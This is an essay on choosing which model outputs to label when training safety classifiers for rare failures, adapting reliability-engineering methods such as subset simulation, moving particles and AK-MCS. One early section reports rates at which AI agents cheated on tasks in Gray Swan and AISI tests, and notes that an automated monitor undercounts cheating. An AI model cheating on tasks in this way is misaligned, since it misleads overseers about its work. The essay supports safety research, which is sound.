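# Choosing which model outputs to label near the failure boundary: design of experiments for safety classifiers when failures are rare

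## The labelling problem when unsafe outputs are rare

A safety classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to flag unsafe prompts or outputs. Companies run one alongside a large language model and block or review whatever it flags. The training examples have to include failures, meaning outputs that break a stated safety requirement, such as a rule against giving instructions for a chemical weapon. Well-trained models seldom produce such outputs, so a developer who labels a random sample spends most of the labelling budget on safe ones. Engineers who study rare accidents in bridges or nuclear plants faced a similar problem with slow computer simulations. They responded by carefully choosing which cases to simulate, an approach known as design of experiments.

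*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier of this kind, which Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Each training example is an exchange, made up of a user's prompt and the model's reply, and is labelled 1 if it contains harmful content and 0 if it does not. The examples include the prompt because some replies, such as a recipe phrased as a riddle, look harmless without it, and classifiers that received only the reply missed such cases.

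Developers have to compensate even when harmful examples are only moderately scarce. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 3.6% of the 34,946 training pairs, or about 1,260, were harmful. The researchers compared six ways of handling the imbalance, including giving harmful pairs more weight in training and repeating them until they made up 20% of the data. Such methods change how much each known failure counts, but they cannot add a kind of failure that nobody has labelled. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of that size would contain three or four failures.

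### What 1 in 10,000 means for a labelling budget

The failure probability, p, is the chance that a random draw from a stated input distribution is a failure. The words "stated input distribution" carry weight: the same model has one p on office correspondence and quite another on a collection of jailbreaks. Take p = 1/10,000 and label random draws one at a time until a failure turns up. The number of labels N follows a geometric distribution,

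$$P(N = n) = (1-p)^{n-1}\,p,$$

with mean 1/p, or 10,000 labels per failure.

The length of such a search varies widely around the mean. Half end within about 6,900 labels, while one in twenty needs more than 30,000. A developer who labels exactly 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. A modest training set of 100 failures would take a million labels on average.

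Rates this low do occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five openly available models and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 replies was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge labelled the replies, so results at these rates call for some caution. A judge that wrongly labelled one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would find a "harmful" reply to 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but it doesn't show how much of Llama's 74.0% is real.

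Even a low failure rate matters when a model handles many requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave well throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. At p = 1/10,000, a model that handles a million requests a day will fail about 100 times a day.

Some failures are common, however. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same results, lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a random sample, about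 one Astra run in 125 would be cheating, compared with more than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash runs, so honest runs are the rarer class for that model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found intermediate rates in its cyber tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. For failures this common, a few hundred random labels are enough, and a more sophisticated sampling method would save little labelling.

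### Estimating a rate is a different job from training a classifier

"Sampling rare failures" can describe two incompatible goals, estimating the failure probability p and training a classifier to recognise failures.

Estimating the failure rate p requires knowing how the sample relates to the input distribution. With n random draws, the relative standard error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$, so estimating p = 1/10,000 to within 10% takes about a million draws. Angell and colleagues needed far fewer draws because they used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to that under the altered one. A reply that is fifty times as likely under the altered model therefore gets a weight of 1/50. This let them estimate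 probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

A training set does not need such bookkeeping. *SafeThinker* (2026) trained its classifier on about 11,000 texts, with 1.2 benign texts for every harmful one, drawn from two general instruction collections and one collection of harmful queries. This ratio is not an estimate of how often harm occurs in the world. For training, the set needs varied failures and safe examples that resemble them.

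A method can estimate how often a model fails without producing any failing text to label. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too small to measure practically by random sampling. Its method searches among a model's internal activations, which are lists of numbers, without having to find a text that would produce them, so an expert has no failing text to read. Trainers also cannot use a balanced training set to measure how often the finished classifier will interrupt ordinary users. For that, Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and set their thresholds so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of it.

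### Three costs

The phrase "cost per failure" is ambiguous because each step in obtaining a labelled failure has its own cost. Someone has to generate the output, a machine usually scores it, and an expert may have to judge it.

Reliability engineers can mostly ignore the distinction. *Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) describes simulations in which a single run takes from a couple of hours to several months. When the run ends, the computer has the number that shows whether the system failed. Reading that number takes no further work, so engineers measure effort by the number of runs.

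With language models, labelling outputs is usually more expensive than generating them. Angell and colleagues generated 3.13 million replies per model for their brute-force comparison, and a judge model scored them all. An expert spending one minute on each reply would need about 52,000 hours. Developers therefore limit human labelling and, where they can, machine labelling too. *DT-Guard* (2026) started from 1.9 million raw samples, used a language model to annotate them, compared its safety verdicts with the original labels, and corrected errors through repeated voting and expert checks. *GLiGuard* (2026) took human verdicts of safe or unsafe from an existing dataset and used machine annotation to label the type of harm only for the unsafe part.

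In the running example, an expert labelling outputs at random reads 10,000 per failure. If a judge screens the outputs first, catching 90% of failures and wrongly flagging 1% of safe outputs, each confirmed failure takes about 11,100 generated and machine-scored outputs, slightly more than before, but only about 112 expert labels. Almost all of those 112 are false alarms, because safe outputs far outnumber failures. A comparison that counted only generations would not show this reduction in expert labelling.

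However, the tenth of failures that the judge misses never reach the expert, so the classifier gets no examples of them. AISI had this problem with the automated monitor that labelled its agents' runs. It tested the monitor against manually identified cases of cheating, but still advised readers to treat its published rates as lower bounds.

### How the engineers' problem maps onto this one

Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) give the standard formulation in *Active learning for structural reliability*. A list of random quantities X, such as loads and material strengths, describes the system. A function g turns each list into a number, and the system fails when g(X) is zero or less. The surface g = 0 is the failure boundary, which engineers call the limit state. Because g takes a lot of computation to evaluate, they evaluate it at a small set of points and fit a surrogate, a faster model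 that approximates g. Walter reverses the sign, so that failure means a score above a threshold, which suits the scores that judges give to texts.

| Structural reliability | Language-model safety |
|---|---|
| Random input: loads, strengths, tolerances | Prompt, plus the chance involved in sampling a reply |
| Simulation run | Model run that produces an output |
| Function g | Score function, such as a judge's grade |
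| Limit state | Line drawn by a safety policy |
| Surrogate | Safety classifier |
| Experimental design | Outputs chosen for labelling |

The parallel is attractive because, as Moustapha and colleagues observe, finding the failure domain (the set of all failing inputs) requires only the sign of g. A surrogate can be badly wrong about the strength of a sturdy bridge as long as it still classifies the bridge as safe. Evaluations far from the failure boundary are therefore largely wasted, and one might hope that the same holds for labels.

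The surrogate row is the loosest match. An engineer's surrogate replaces a known function that takes a lot of computation to run. One more run of that function settles any doubtful point, and repeating the run gives the same answer. A safety classifier imitates human judgement, and no program can be run to settle a doubtful case. Two experts may read the same policy and disagree, and asking a third may not resolve the disagreement. *DT-Guard* allows for this by adding a third label, "borderline", to safe and unsafe, a category that the equation g = 0 does not have.

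The surrogate and the classifier also have different uses. The surrogate is only needed until it yields an estimate of p, and nobody changes the distribution of loads in the meantime to make the bridge fall. The classifier is the product, and once it is deployed, users study what it blocks and rewrite their requests to get past it.

### Which boundary?

Advice to label "near the boundary" leaves open which boundary it means, and in safety work there are three.

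The policy's boundary is where a careful expert applying the written rules would change the verdict from safe to unsafe, while the score threshold's boundary is where a score function crosses a cut-off that someone chose. Angell and colleagues used a judge whose possible grades were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 could have given a higher p for the same replies.

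The current classifier's boundary is where the model in training switches its prediction, and it can move after every round of labelling. The classifier outputs a score, so its owner can also move the boundary without retraining by changing the threshold at which a text is flagged. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two thresholds for the same classifier. One maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of harmful texts it flags) and specificity (the share of safe texts it passes). The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier flags every known one, however many false alarms result.

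The same text can fall in a different place relative to each boundary. Consider a reply that explains in general terms why deceptive emails fool people. An expert might find it plainly permissible, which puts it well inside the policy's safe region. A judge might grade it 0.75, on the unsafe side of the judge's threshold, and a half-trained classifier might give it a probability of harm of exactly 0.5, which is on the classifier's decision boundary.

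Engineers avoid most of this because g defines failure in their setting. The policy and the score threshold therefore coincide, and more runs move the surrogate's boundary towards the true one. If a developer trains a classifier on a judge's verdicts, more verdicts move its boundary towards the judge's, but any gap between the judge and the policy remains. Closing that gap takes expert labels, so it matters a good deal which outputs the experts label.

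There are four main views on which outputs to label. Reliability engineers aim their first trials at the failure boundary, which under ideal conditions takes an average of log(1/p) steps per failure, or about nine in the running example. They then refine the boundary with a surrogate. Proponents of uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, label the cases whose class the current classifier predicts with least confidence. Red teamers search for inputs that cause failures, by hand or with programs. Defenders of random and spread-out sampling distrust all three approaches, because the score, classifier or attacker that guides the labelling can miss some failures.

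## The case for going to the boundary first: how reliability engineers reach failures in few trials

The figure of nine steps comes from splitting, a family of methods that reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose that one case in ten scores above a first level, one in ten of those scores above a second level, and so on for four levels. Only one case in 10,000 gets past the fourth. But anyone who can draw fresh cases from above each level in turn never faces odds worse than one in ten. In symbols, for rising levels $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the last of which is the failure threshold,

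$$p = P(g(X)>q_1)\times P(g(X)>q_2\mid g(X)>q_1)\times\cdots\times P(g(X)>q_m\mid g(X)>q_{m-1}).$$

Walter traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris used it to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth used it to simulate chain molecules. Au and Beck brought it to structural reliability in 2001 under the name subset simulation.

Bourinet describes the procedure in *Strengths and limits of reliability assessment methods*. The engineer draws perhaps 1,000 random cases, runs the simulation on each, and sets the first level so that a tenth of them score above it. Each of those 100 cases starts a Markov chain, which here is a sequence of small random changes to the case. Whenever a change would take the score below the level, the engineer discards it and keeps the case as it was. The chains bring the population back up to 1,000, all above the first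 level. The engineer then sets a second level in the same way, and continues until the level passes the failure threshold.

In the running example, where p = 1/10,000, subset simulation takes about 3,700 evaluations and produces about 100 failures, many of them similar to one another. Bourinet concludes that the method works on almost all engineering problems of practical interest, and that the number of evaluations it needs doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But several thousand evaluations are too many when each one is slow. At two hours each, 3,700 evaluations would occupy one computer for ten months.

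Subset simulation also requires the engineer to choose the levels. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) spaced them as closely as possible, so each step replaces only the lowest-scoring of the N cases. Their version makes the best use of each evaluation, but the steps must run one after another, so extra computers don't help. Walter, then at the French atomic energy commission, found that following each case separately removes the need for fixed levels.

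### Why the number of moves is log(1/p)

Walter's procedure for a single case starts by drawing a case at random and noting its score. The next case is drawn at random from among all those that score higher than the previous one, and this step repeats until a score passes the failure threshold. Each redraw is a move, and the sequence is a random walk that only goes up.

To count the moves, it helps to measure progress by rarity instead of by the raw score. Define

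$$\Lambda(s) = -\log P(g(X) > s),$$

using natural logarithms. This quantity is 0 for a score that every case exceeds, about 0.69 for the median score, and log(1/p) at the failure threshold, which is 9.21 in the running example. If $q_m$ is the score after m draws, the next draw raises the rarity by

$$\Lambda(q_{m+1}) - \Lambda(q_m) = -\log P\big(g(X) > q_{m+1} \mid g(X) > q_m\big).$$

The probability on the right is the share of cases above the old score that also lie above the new one. Since the new case is drawn at random from the cases above the old score, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The share is therefore a uniform random number U between 0 and 1. The increment, −log U, exceeds t exactly when U is below $e^{-t}$, which happens with probability $e^{-t}$. The increment therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1.

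The same argument applies at every move, whatever the earlier scores were, so the increments are independent. Points on a line with independent exponential gaps of mean 1 form a Poisson process, and the number of them that fall before a distance t has a Poisson distribution with mean t. Setting t = log(1/p) gives the number of moves M:

$$P(M = k) = p\,\frac{(\log 1/p)^k}{k!}.$$

For k = 0, the formula correctly gives p, because no moves are needed when the first random draw is itself a failure.

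In the running example, the walk takes an average of 9.2 moves after the opening draw to reach a failure, compared with 10,000 draws for random drawing. About 90% of walks take between 5 and 14 moves. The gap is smaller when failures are more common. The seminar talk *Rare event simulation* (Walter, 2015) uses a normally distributed score that fails when it is more than two standard deviations above the mean. There, p is 0.0228, and reaching a failure takes an average of 44 random draws or 3.8 moves. The walk lengthens slowly as failures get rarer, averaging 13.8 moves at p = 1/1,000,000.

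The result holds under two conditions. There must be a way to draw at random from the cases above a given score, and the score must have a continuous distribution, because with ties the ranks would no longer be uniform. Walter (2015) later took up the problem of ties in *Rare event simulation and splitting for discontinuous random variables*.

Nearly all of the saving depends on the second condition. An engineer could meet it crudely by drawing random cases and discarding those that don't beat the current score. The moves would be the successive record scores in an ordinary random search, which would still take 10,000 draws on average. By Walter's theorem, such a search sets only about nine records after the first draw. To skip the thousands of draws between records, the engineer needs another way to get from one high-scoring case to the next.

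### What a conditional draw costs

That means is again a Markov chain. In Walter's examples each input is a list of numbers x that follows a standard normal distribution, or that the engineer has converted to one. The chain produces a nearby list,

$$x^* = \frac{x + \sigma W}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

where W is fresh normal noise and σ = 0.3. The division by the square root keeps x* standard normal, so repeated changes don't drift away from the input distribution. If x* scores above the current level the chain goes there, and otherwise it stays put. Walter repeats this T = 20 times and takes the last position as the new draw.

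Each of the 20 attempts requires a separate evaluation of the score, so the running example takes about 20 × 9.2 = 184 evaluations per failure, plus one for the initial draw.

Even after 20 attempts, a chain's last position still depends on its first. Without any level to stay above, the correlation between the two would be about 0.4. Walter therefore moves at least ten cases together and starts each chain from another case that already lies above the level, avoiding any that descend from the case he is moving. Proppe and Kaupp (2022), in *On information fusion for reliability estimation with multifidelity models*, also require a long enough chain and unrelated starting points for an unbiased estimate. They used T = 5 in their examples, which would reduce the running example to about 46 evaluations.

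To find a single failure, the walk needs fewer evaluations on average than random drawing when T log(1/p) is less than 1/p. With T = 20, this holds when p is below about 1.1%, and with T = 5, when p is below about 8%. At 0.8%, the rate at which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in Gray Swan's tests, a walk with T = 20 would average 97 evaluations and random drawing 125, a difference that would hardly justify setting up the walk. At 1 in 10,000, random drawing would need 54 times as many evaluations as the walk.

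Walter's own break-even point is lower, at p of about 0.1%, because he was comparing the cost of estimating p to a set precision. N walks estimate p with a relative error of about

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{N}}.$$

Reaching a given δ therefore takes $\log(1/p)/\delta^2$ walks of $T\log(1/p)$ evaluations each, while random sampling takes $1/(p\,\delta^2)$ evaluations. The ratio of the first total to the second is $T\,p\,(\log p)^2$, so with T = 20 the two methods need the same number of evaluations when p is about 0.001. Estimating p = 1/10,000 to within 10% takes about 170,000 evaluations with walks and a million with random sampling. This reduction of about sixfold is much smaller than the 54-fold reduction for finding a single failure, because rarer failures require more walks as well as longer ones.

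The gain in estimating p is even smaller when the comparison is with subset simulation. Walter calculates that his version is 1.5 times as fast as subset simulation with levels set so that a tenth of cases pass each one, while Proppe and Kaupp describe the two methods as comparable in accuracy and efficiency. Walter's paper also presents a second algorithm, designed only to reach failures and not to estimate p, which is more useful for deciding which cases to evaluate.

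### Why the first design has to contain failures

Engineers who use a surrogate run their simulations in two stages. They choose the first set of runs before any surrogate exists, then use the surrogate to help choose the rest. Walter argues that if the first set contains no failures, the second stage is very unlikely to find the boundary. By the time the engineer notices, there may be no computing time left for another attempt.

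The usual surrogate in this work is a Gaussian process, also called Kriging. It passes through every known result and gives a predicted score, with a standard deviation, at every other point. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) points out that it is most accurate close to the points already tested, which may be far from the boundary. Far from those points, the prediction returns to a default value called the trend, which engineers often estimate from the data. If every result so far is safe, the estimated trend is also a safe score, and the surrogate predicts that all untested regions are safe. The standard deviation is large in those regions, so later runs may still test points there, but the regions are very large and only a small part of them may fail.

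Both common ways to choose a first design tend to miss that corner. A space-filling design spreads its points evenly over the range of every input. Even with only three values per variable, covering all the combinations takes 9 runs for two variables, 6,561 for eight and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Engineers limited to a few dozen runs therefore leave most of the space empty.

A density-based design avoids this growth by following the input distribution. In AK-MCS, a surrogate method that Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011, the engineer draws a large random population and picks a few representative members by clustering. But these members are ordinary cases, which are safe. Even 100 plain random draws would have only a 1% chance of including a failure at p = 1/10,000. *General multi-fidelity surrogate models* (2022) similarly warns that adaptive surrogate methods can break down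 when p is small and the failures lie far from typical inputs.

### Letting a surrogate steer the walk

A random walk like Walter's would put failures into the first design, but 184 runs for each would use up most budgets. His way round this, Algorithm 8 in the paper, relies on the fact that a first design doesn't have to be an exact random sample. It only has to include some failures. Predictions from a surrogate can therefore stand in for most of the evaluations within each chain:

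1. Draw d + 1 cases at random, where d is the number of input variables, and run the simulation on each.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results, with its trend fixed at the failure threshold.
3. Begin a walk by drawing a new random case, running the simulation on it and refitting the surrogate.
4. Make 20 small random changes in succession, keeping a change only if the surrogate predicts a higher score than before.
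5. Run the simulation once on the resulting case and refit the surrogate. If the true score turns out lower than before the move, return to the earlier case but keep the new result as training data.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until a true score passes the threshold. Then go back to step 3 for the next walk, until there are enough failures.

Fixing the trend at the threshold addresses the false reassurance described above. While all known results are safe, predictions are low near them and rise towards the threshold further away, so the walk tends to leave the region already explored. Walter describes each move as going to "the end of the information".

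A move now takes one true evaluation where it used to take 20. For $N_{\text{fail}}$ failures, the expected size of the first design is

$$N_{\text{DoE}} \approx d + 1 + N_{\text{fail}}\log(1/p).$$

The d + 1 opening points are the fewest that let the engineer fit the surrogate, which has one length scale per input variable and an overall standard deviation. With eight inputs and p = 1/10,000, finding ten failures should take about 101 evaluations, compared with 100,000 by random drawing. A strict count would add ten more, because the formula leaves out the random case that starts each walk. The number of opening points grows only linearly with d, but it can still make up most of the total. An input of 1,000 numbers would need 1,001 evaluations before the first walk began.

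### What Walter's tests found

Walter tried the algorithm on nine test problems, asking for ten failing points each time. The last column below is simply 10/p.

| Test problem | Inputs | p | Predicted evaluations | Actual evaluations | Random draws for ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch function | 2 | 0.0023 | 64 | 34 | 4,400 |
| Parabolic boundary | 2 | 0.0029 | 61 | 31 | 3,400 |
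| Concave failure domain | 2 | 0.0048 | 56 | 36 | 2,100 |
| Concave failure domain | 20 | 0.0023 | 82 | 53 | 4,400 |
| Concave failure domain | 50 | 0.0019 | 114 | 82 | 5,400 |
| Oscillator, weak spring | 8 | 0.0048 | 63 | 48 | 2,100 |
| Oscillator, medium spring | 8 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 110 | 78 | 224,000 |
| Oscillator, strong spring | 8 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 157 | 113 | 27 million |
| Watermark detection | 20 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 259 | 259 | 213 billion |

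The oscillator consists of two masses on springs, shaken at the base, and it fails when the force on the second spring exceeds the spring's capacity. Raising that capacity makes failure rarer. Bourinet, who used the same problem, notes that its boundary is highly curved and that the problem is very difficult for the standard method of locating the most probable failure. Walter's algorithm needed 113 evaluations to reach ten failures when the odds of failure were about 1 in 2.7 million.

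In eight of the nine tests, the algorithm did better than its formula predicted, by 23% to 49%. The theorem behind the formula assumes that each move is a random draw from above the current score. In Algorithm 8, the threshold rises with every change the surrogate favours, so one move can raise it several times. The formula therefore gives only a rough budget.

The exact match on watermark detection is a coincidence. Ten walks there took 34, 61, 16, 25, 16, 14, 13, 18, 20 and 21 evaluations. A Poisson count with a mean of 23.8 has a standard deviation of about 4.9 and would practically never reach 61. The first two walks took more evaluations than predicted, seven of the other eight took fewer, and the differences happened to cancel in the total.

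These results show that the method reaches failures in few evaluations when a Gaussian process can learn the score from a few dozen points. All nine problems are formulas that a computer evaluates instantly, and all take a modest list of numbers as input. Walter counted only evaluations and did not compare the surrogates fitted to these designs with surrogates fitted to the same number of evenly spread or clustered points, so the tests don't show how much the early failures improve the final result.

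### Why the walk ends near the boundary

Walter's ideal first design would contain only pairs of points that straddle the failure boundary. His random walk was not designed to produce such pairs, but it comes close because it stops at the first failure.

In the exact version of the walk, with true conditional draws, the final case is a random draw from all failures. When failures are rare, most of them usually lie just past the threshold. For example, if the score has a standard normal distribution and p = 1/10,000, the threshold is 3.72 and half of all failures score below 3.89. The last safe case before the failure tends to lie just under the threshold, because the remaining gap in rarity is also roughly exponential with mean 1. Its median score in this example is 3.54, which only 2 cases in 10,000 exceed.

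Two cases can have similar scores without resembling each other, just as two very different bridges can both be close to collapse. In Algorithm 8 the pair will usually be similar, because each move makes at most 20 small changes to the previous case. The boundary here is also the score function's, which may differ from the policy's.

The argument for marginal failures also depends on how the scores are distributed. If safe cases all score near 0 and failures all score near 1, there are no marginal cases to find and no intermediate scores to guide the walk toward failures.

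### When the failing points gather in one place

Walter supposes that most of the later watermark walks were fast because the algorithm found one path into the failure domain and then put all the points in the same area. In that problem, the input is a direction in 20-dimensional space, and it counts as a failure if it lies within a narrow cone around a fixed axis, pointing either way along it. Failures therefore form two equal regions on opposite sides of the space, and points in only one area would miss half of them.

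The surrogate makes this likely. Before the first failure, its predictions hardly exceed the threshold anywhere. Afterwards they exceed it around that failure, and any later walk that comes within range will climb towards the same spot. The surrogate gives no help in finding other routes to failure.

The exact walks don't have this weakness. Independent walks end in independent random failures, so with two equal regions the chance of all ten landing in the same one is 1 in 512. That independence is part of the reason each move takes 20 evaluations, and Algorithm 8 avoids most of those evaluations by giving up the independence. Proppe and Kaupp describe a related danger in using a rough simulation to choose moves for an accurate one. A case may pass the rough model's level but not the accurate model's, or the reverse, and if the rough model fixes some of the inputs, the walk can't reach parts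 of the region it should explore.

An engineer who misses one of two equal failure regions could halve the estimate of p. The omission may do more harm to a classifier, because its training set needs varied failures. A developer who pays for ten labels and gets ten versions of the same recipe for the same poison learns roughly as much as from one. The same doubt applies to the four-branch function, whose failures lie in four separate parts of the plane. The total of 34 evaluations for ten failures doesn't show how many of those parts the algorithm visited.

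Walter called this clustering an open problem and suggested self-avoiding walks, which avoid places that earlier walks have visited. It would take less work to divide the input distribution in advance, for instance by type of load or request, and run separate walks in each part. But this guards only against gaps between the parts the engineer thought to separate.

### Later use

Engineers have adopted the random walk more readily than the first-design method. Proppe (2017), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation Methods for Structural Reliability Analysis*, compared it with subset simulation on problems with few or many inputs, focusing on how to avoid correlated samples. Proppe (2021), in *The moving particles method for reliability estimation*, extended it to sets of models of differing accuracy and showed how to estimate, without further runs, how sensitive p is to the assumed input distribution.

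Proppe and Kaupp further developed the combination of rough and accurate models. In a heat-flow example, they ran 1,000 walks on a rough model and ten on both the rough and the accurate one. In a second example, based on an equation from fluid dynamics, adding a very small amount of the better model cut the error from 15.3% to 8.8% at the coarsest setting but raised it from 2.7% to 4.7% at the finest. All of this work is about estimating p, and none of it tests Algorithm 8 as a source of training points.

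Bourinet came to a similar idea after combining subset simulation with a support vector machine, a surrogate that learns a dividing surface between two classes. He decided that learning each intermediate level accurately wasted time. His later method uses Markov chains to produce training points that move gradually into the failure domain and fill it. Walter had also complained that such combinations put far too many design points in regions that turned out not to matter.

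The best evidence of what practitioners do with a first design comes from an R package that Walter helped write. *Methods in Structural Reliability*, by Iooss, Walter and colleagues, documents a version built in May 2026. One function runs the upward random walk, and its example uses the walk to collect failing samples. The package's surrogate methods choose their first points differently by default. AK-MCS clusters a normally distributed population, while Walter's later method, Bayesian Moving Particles, spreads the points uniformly over a sphere with a radius of about 6.4 standard deviations, where failures are more likely.

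The defaults don't prove that Algorithm 8 performed badly, and users can supply their own first design. But a sphere of that size is much simpler to program, and it reaches extreme inputs in every direction, which also makes clustering less of a worry. The sphere works because the engineer has converted the inputs to standard normal variables and knows that extreme values are far from the centre. Where no such conversion exists, a score that rises towards failure may be the only guide. *Reliability analysis of performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2025) proposes another approach, for scores that vary smoothly, which detects failure surfaces as it samples.

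Walter also left open the question of what to do once the first design contains failures. The usual refinement strategies search the whole input space again. He compared this to backtracking because it doesn't use the surrogate's new information about the area near the failing points. He reported promising results from strategies that start at those points and follow the boundary outwards.

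## The case for refining the boundary with a surrogate model

After the first design, an engineer may have a few dozen results and a budget for a few hundred more runs. Engineers usually use a surrogate to predict the score of every case in a large random population, then simulate only the cases whose predictions are most likely to be on the wrong side of the failure threshold. On test problems with two to seven inputs, they have classified populations of up to 100 million cases this way with no more than 600 runs.

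### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar scores. Before any runs, it treats the score at every point as a draw from a normal distribution with mean m (the trend) and standard deviation s. A function called the kernel gives the correlation between the scores at any two points, which is close to 1 for neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. Each input has a length scale that determines how quickly the correlation falls along that input, and the software usually estimates it from the completed runs.

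The simplest case has one completed run, with score y. If the kernel gives a correlation of r between that run and a new point x, the predicted score and its standard deviation at x are

$$\mu(x) = m + r\,(y - m), \qquad \sigma(x) = s\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

At r = 0.9, the prediction moves nine-tenths of the way from the trend to the known score, and the standard deviation falls to 44% of s. At r = 0, the run has no effect on the prediction. Moran and Morato (2026), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning*, give the general form for many runs:

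$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here **y** lists the known scores, **k** holds the covariances between x and each completed run, and **K** holds the covariances among the completed runs. The known scores appear in the formula for the prediction but not in the one for the standard deviation. If the kernel's settings are held fixed, an engineer can therefore calculate how much a new run would reduce the standard deviation at any point before making the run.

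### AK-MCS step by step

The AK-MCS method of Echard, Gayton and Lemaire turns these two numbers into a procedure. With t as the failure threshold, it goes as follows:

1. Draw a large random population from the input distribution, perhaps a million cases, without simulating them.
2. Run the simulation on a small first design and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. For every member x of the population, calculate $U(x) = |\mu(x) - t| \,/\, \sigma(x)$.
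4. If the smallest U is 2 or less, run the simulation on that member, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.
5. Once every U exceeds 2, estimate p as the share of the population with a predicted score above t.
6. If the population contains too few predicted failures for a precise estimate, enlarge it and continue from step 3.

U is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the threshold. Because the surrogate's uncertainty is normally distributed, the chance that the true score lies on the other side of the threshold is Φ(−U), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When the procedure stops, U is at least 2 for every member, so if the surrogate's standard deviations are accurate, each member has at most a Φ(−2), or about 2.3%, chance of being on the wrong side.

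Suppose a part fails when its stress exceeds 100, and the engineer has one run left. The surrogate predicts a stress of 97 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 80 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 16. U, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the threshold, is 3 for A and 1.25 for B, so the chance of a wrong classification is 0.13% for A and 10.6% for B. The engineer runs B, even though A's predicted stress is much closer to the threshold.

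### Other rules for choosing the next run

Suppose we add a candidate C, with a predicted stress of 99.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its U is 0.5, so AK-MCS would run C before B. But the surrogate's prediction for C already has little uncertainty, and running C would reveal little about other cases. B lies in a poorly explored region that could contain undiscovered failures.

Expected feasibility, which Bichon and colleagues proposed in 2008, gives more credit to such regions. Its usual form is

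$$\mathrm{EFF}(x) = E\big[\max\big(2\sigma(x) - |g(x) - t|,\ 0\big)\big],$$

where the average is over the scores that the surrogate considers possible at x. Between two candidates with the same U, this rule favours the one with the larger standard deviation.

| Candidate | Predicted stress | Standard deviation | U | Chance of wrong side | Expected feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 1 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.08 |
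| B | 80 | 16 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 12.5 |
| C | 99.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.23 |

Both rules score each candidate on its own. Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed for this problem in 2012, also accounts for what a run would reveal about the rest of the population. For each candidate, the software updates the surrogate for each score that a run might return and calculates how uncertain p would still be. The engineer then runs the candidate expected to leave the least uncertainty. This takes more computing time. For a budget of 200 runs, Moran and Morato needed about three hours with a look-ahead rule of this kind and less than half an hour with U or expected feasibility. The difference hardly matters if each simulation takes a day.

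In *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, Wang, Lin and Li (2015) proposed a rule for locating the boundary itself instead of estimating p. They assign a probability distribution to the boundary's location and choose the runs that they expect to change this distribution most, as measured by relative entropy. Like stepwise uncertainty reduction, their rule can choose several points at once to simulate in parallel. It produced smaller errors than stepwise uncertainty reduction on a test with two input variables and 13 runs, but about a quarter of all inputs failed in that test, so the result is weak evidence about rare failures.

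Moran and Morato ran a broader comparison of 11 rules on six test problems, with 15 starting designs for each. U came tenth overall. It did worst on two versions of the four-branch function, where failures lie in four separate regions, and usually failed to reach the accuracy target within 200 runs. But U had the best average rank on the two-mass oscillator that Walter also used. It took a median of 139 runs to estimate p to within 10%, compared with 248 for expected feasibility.

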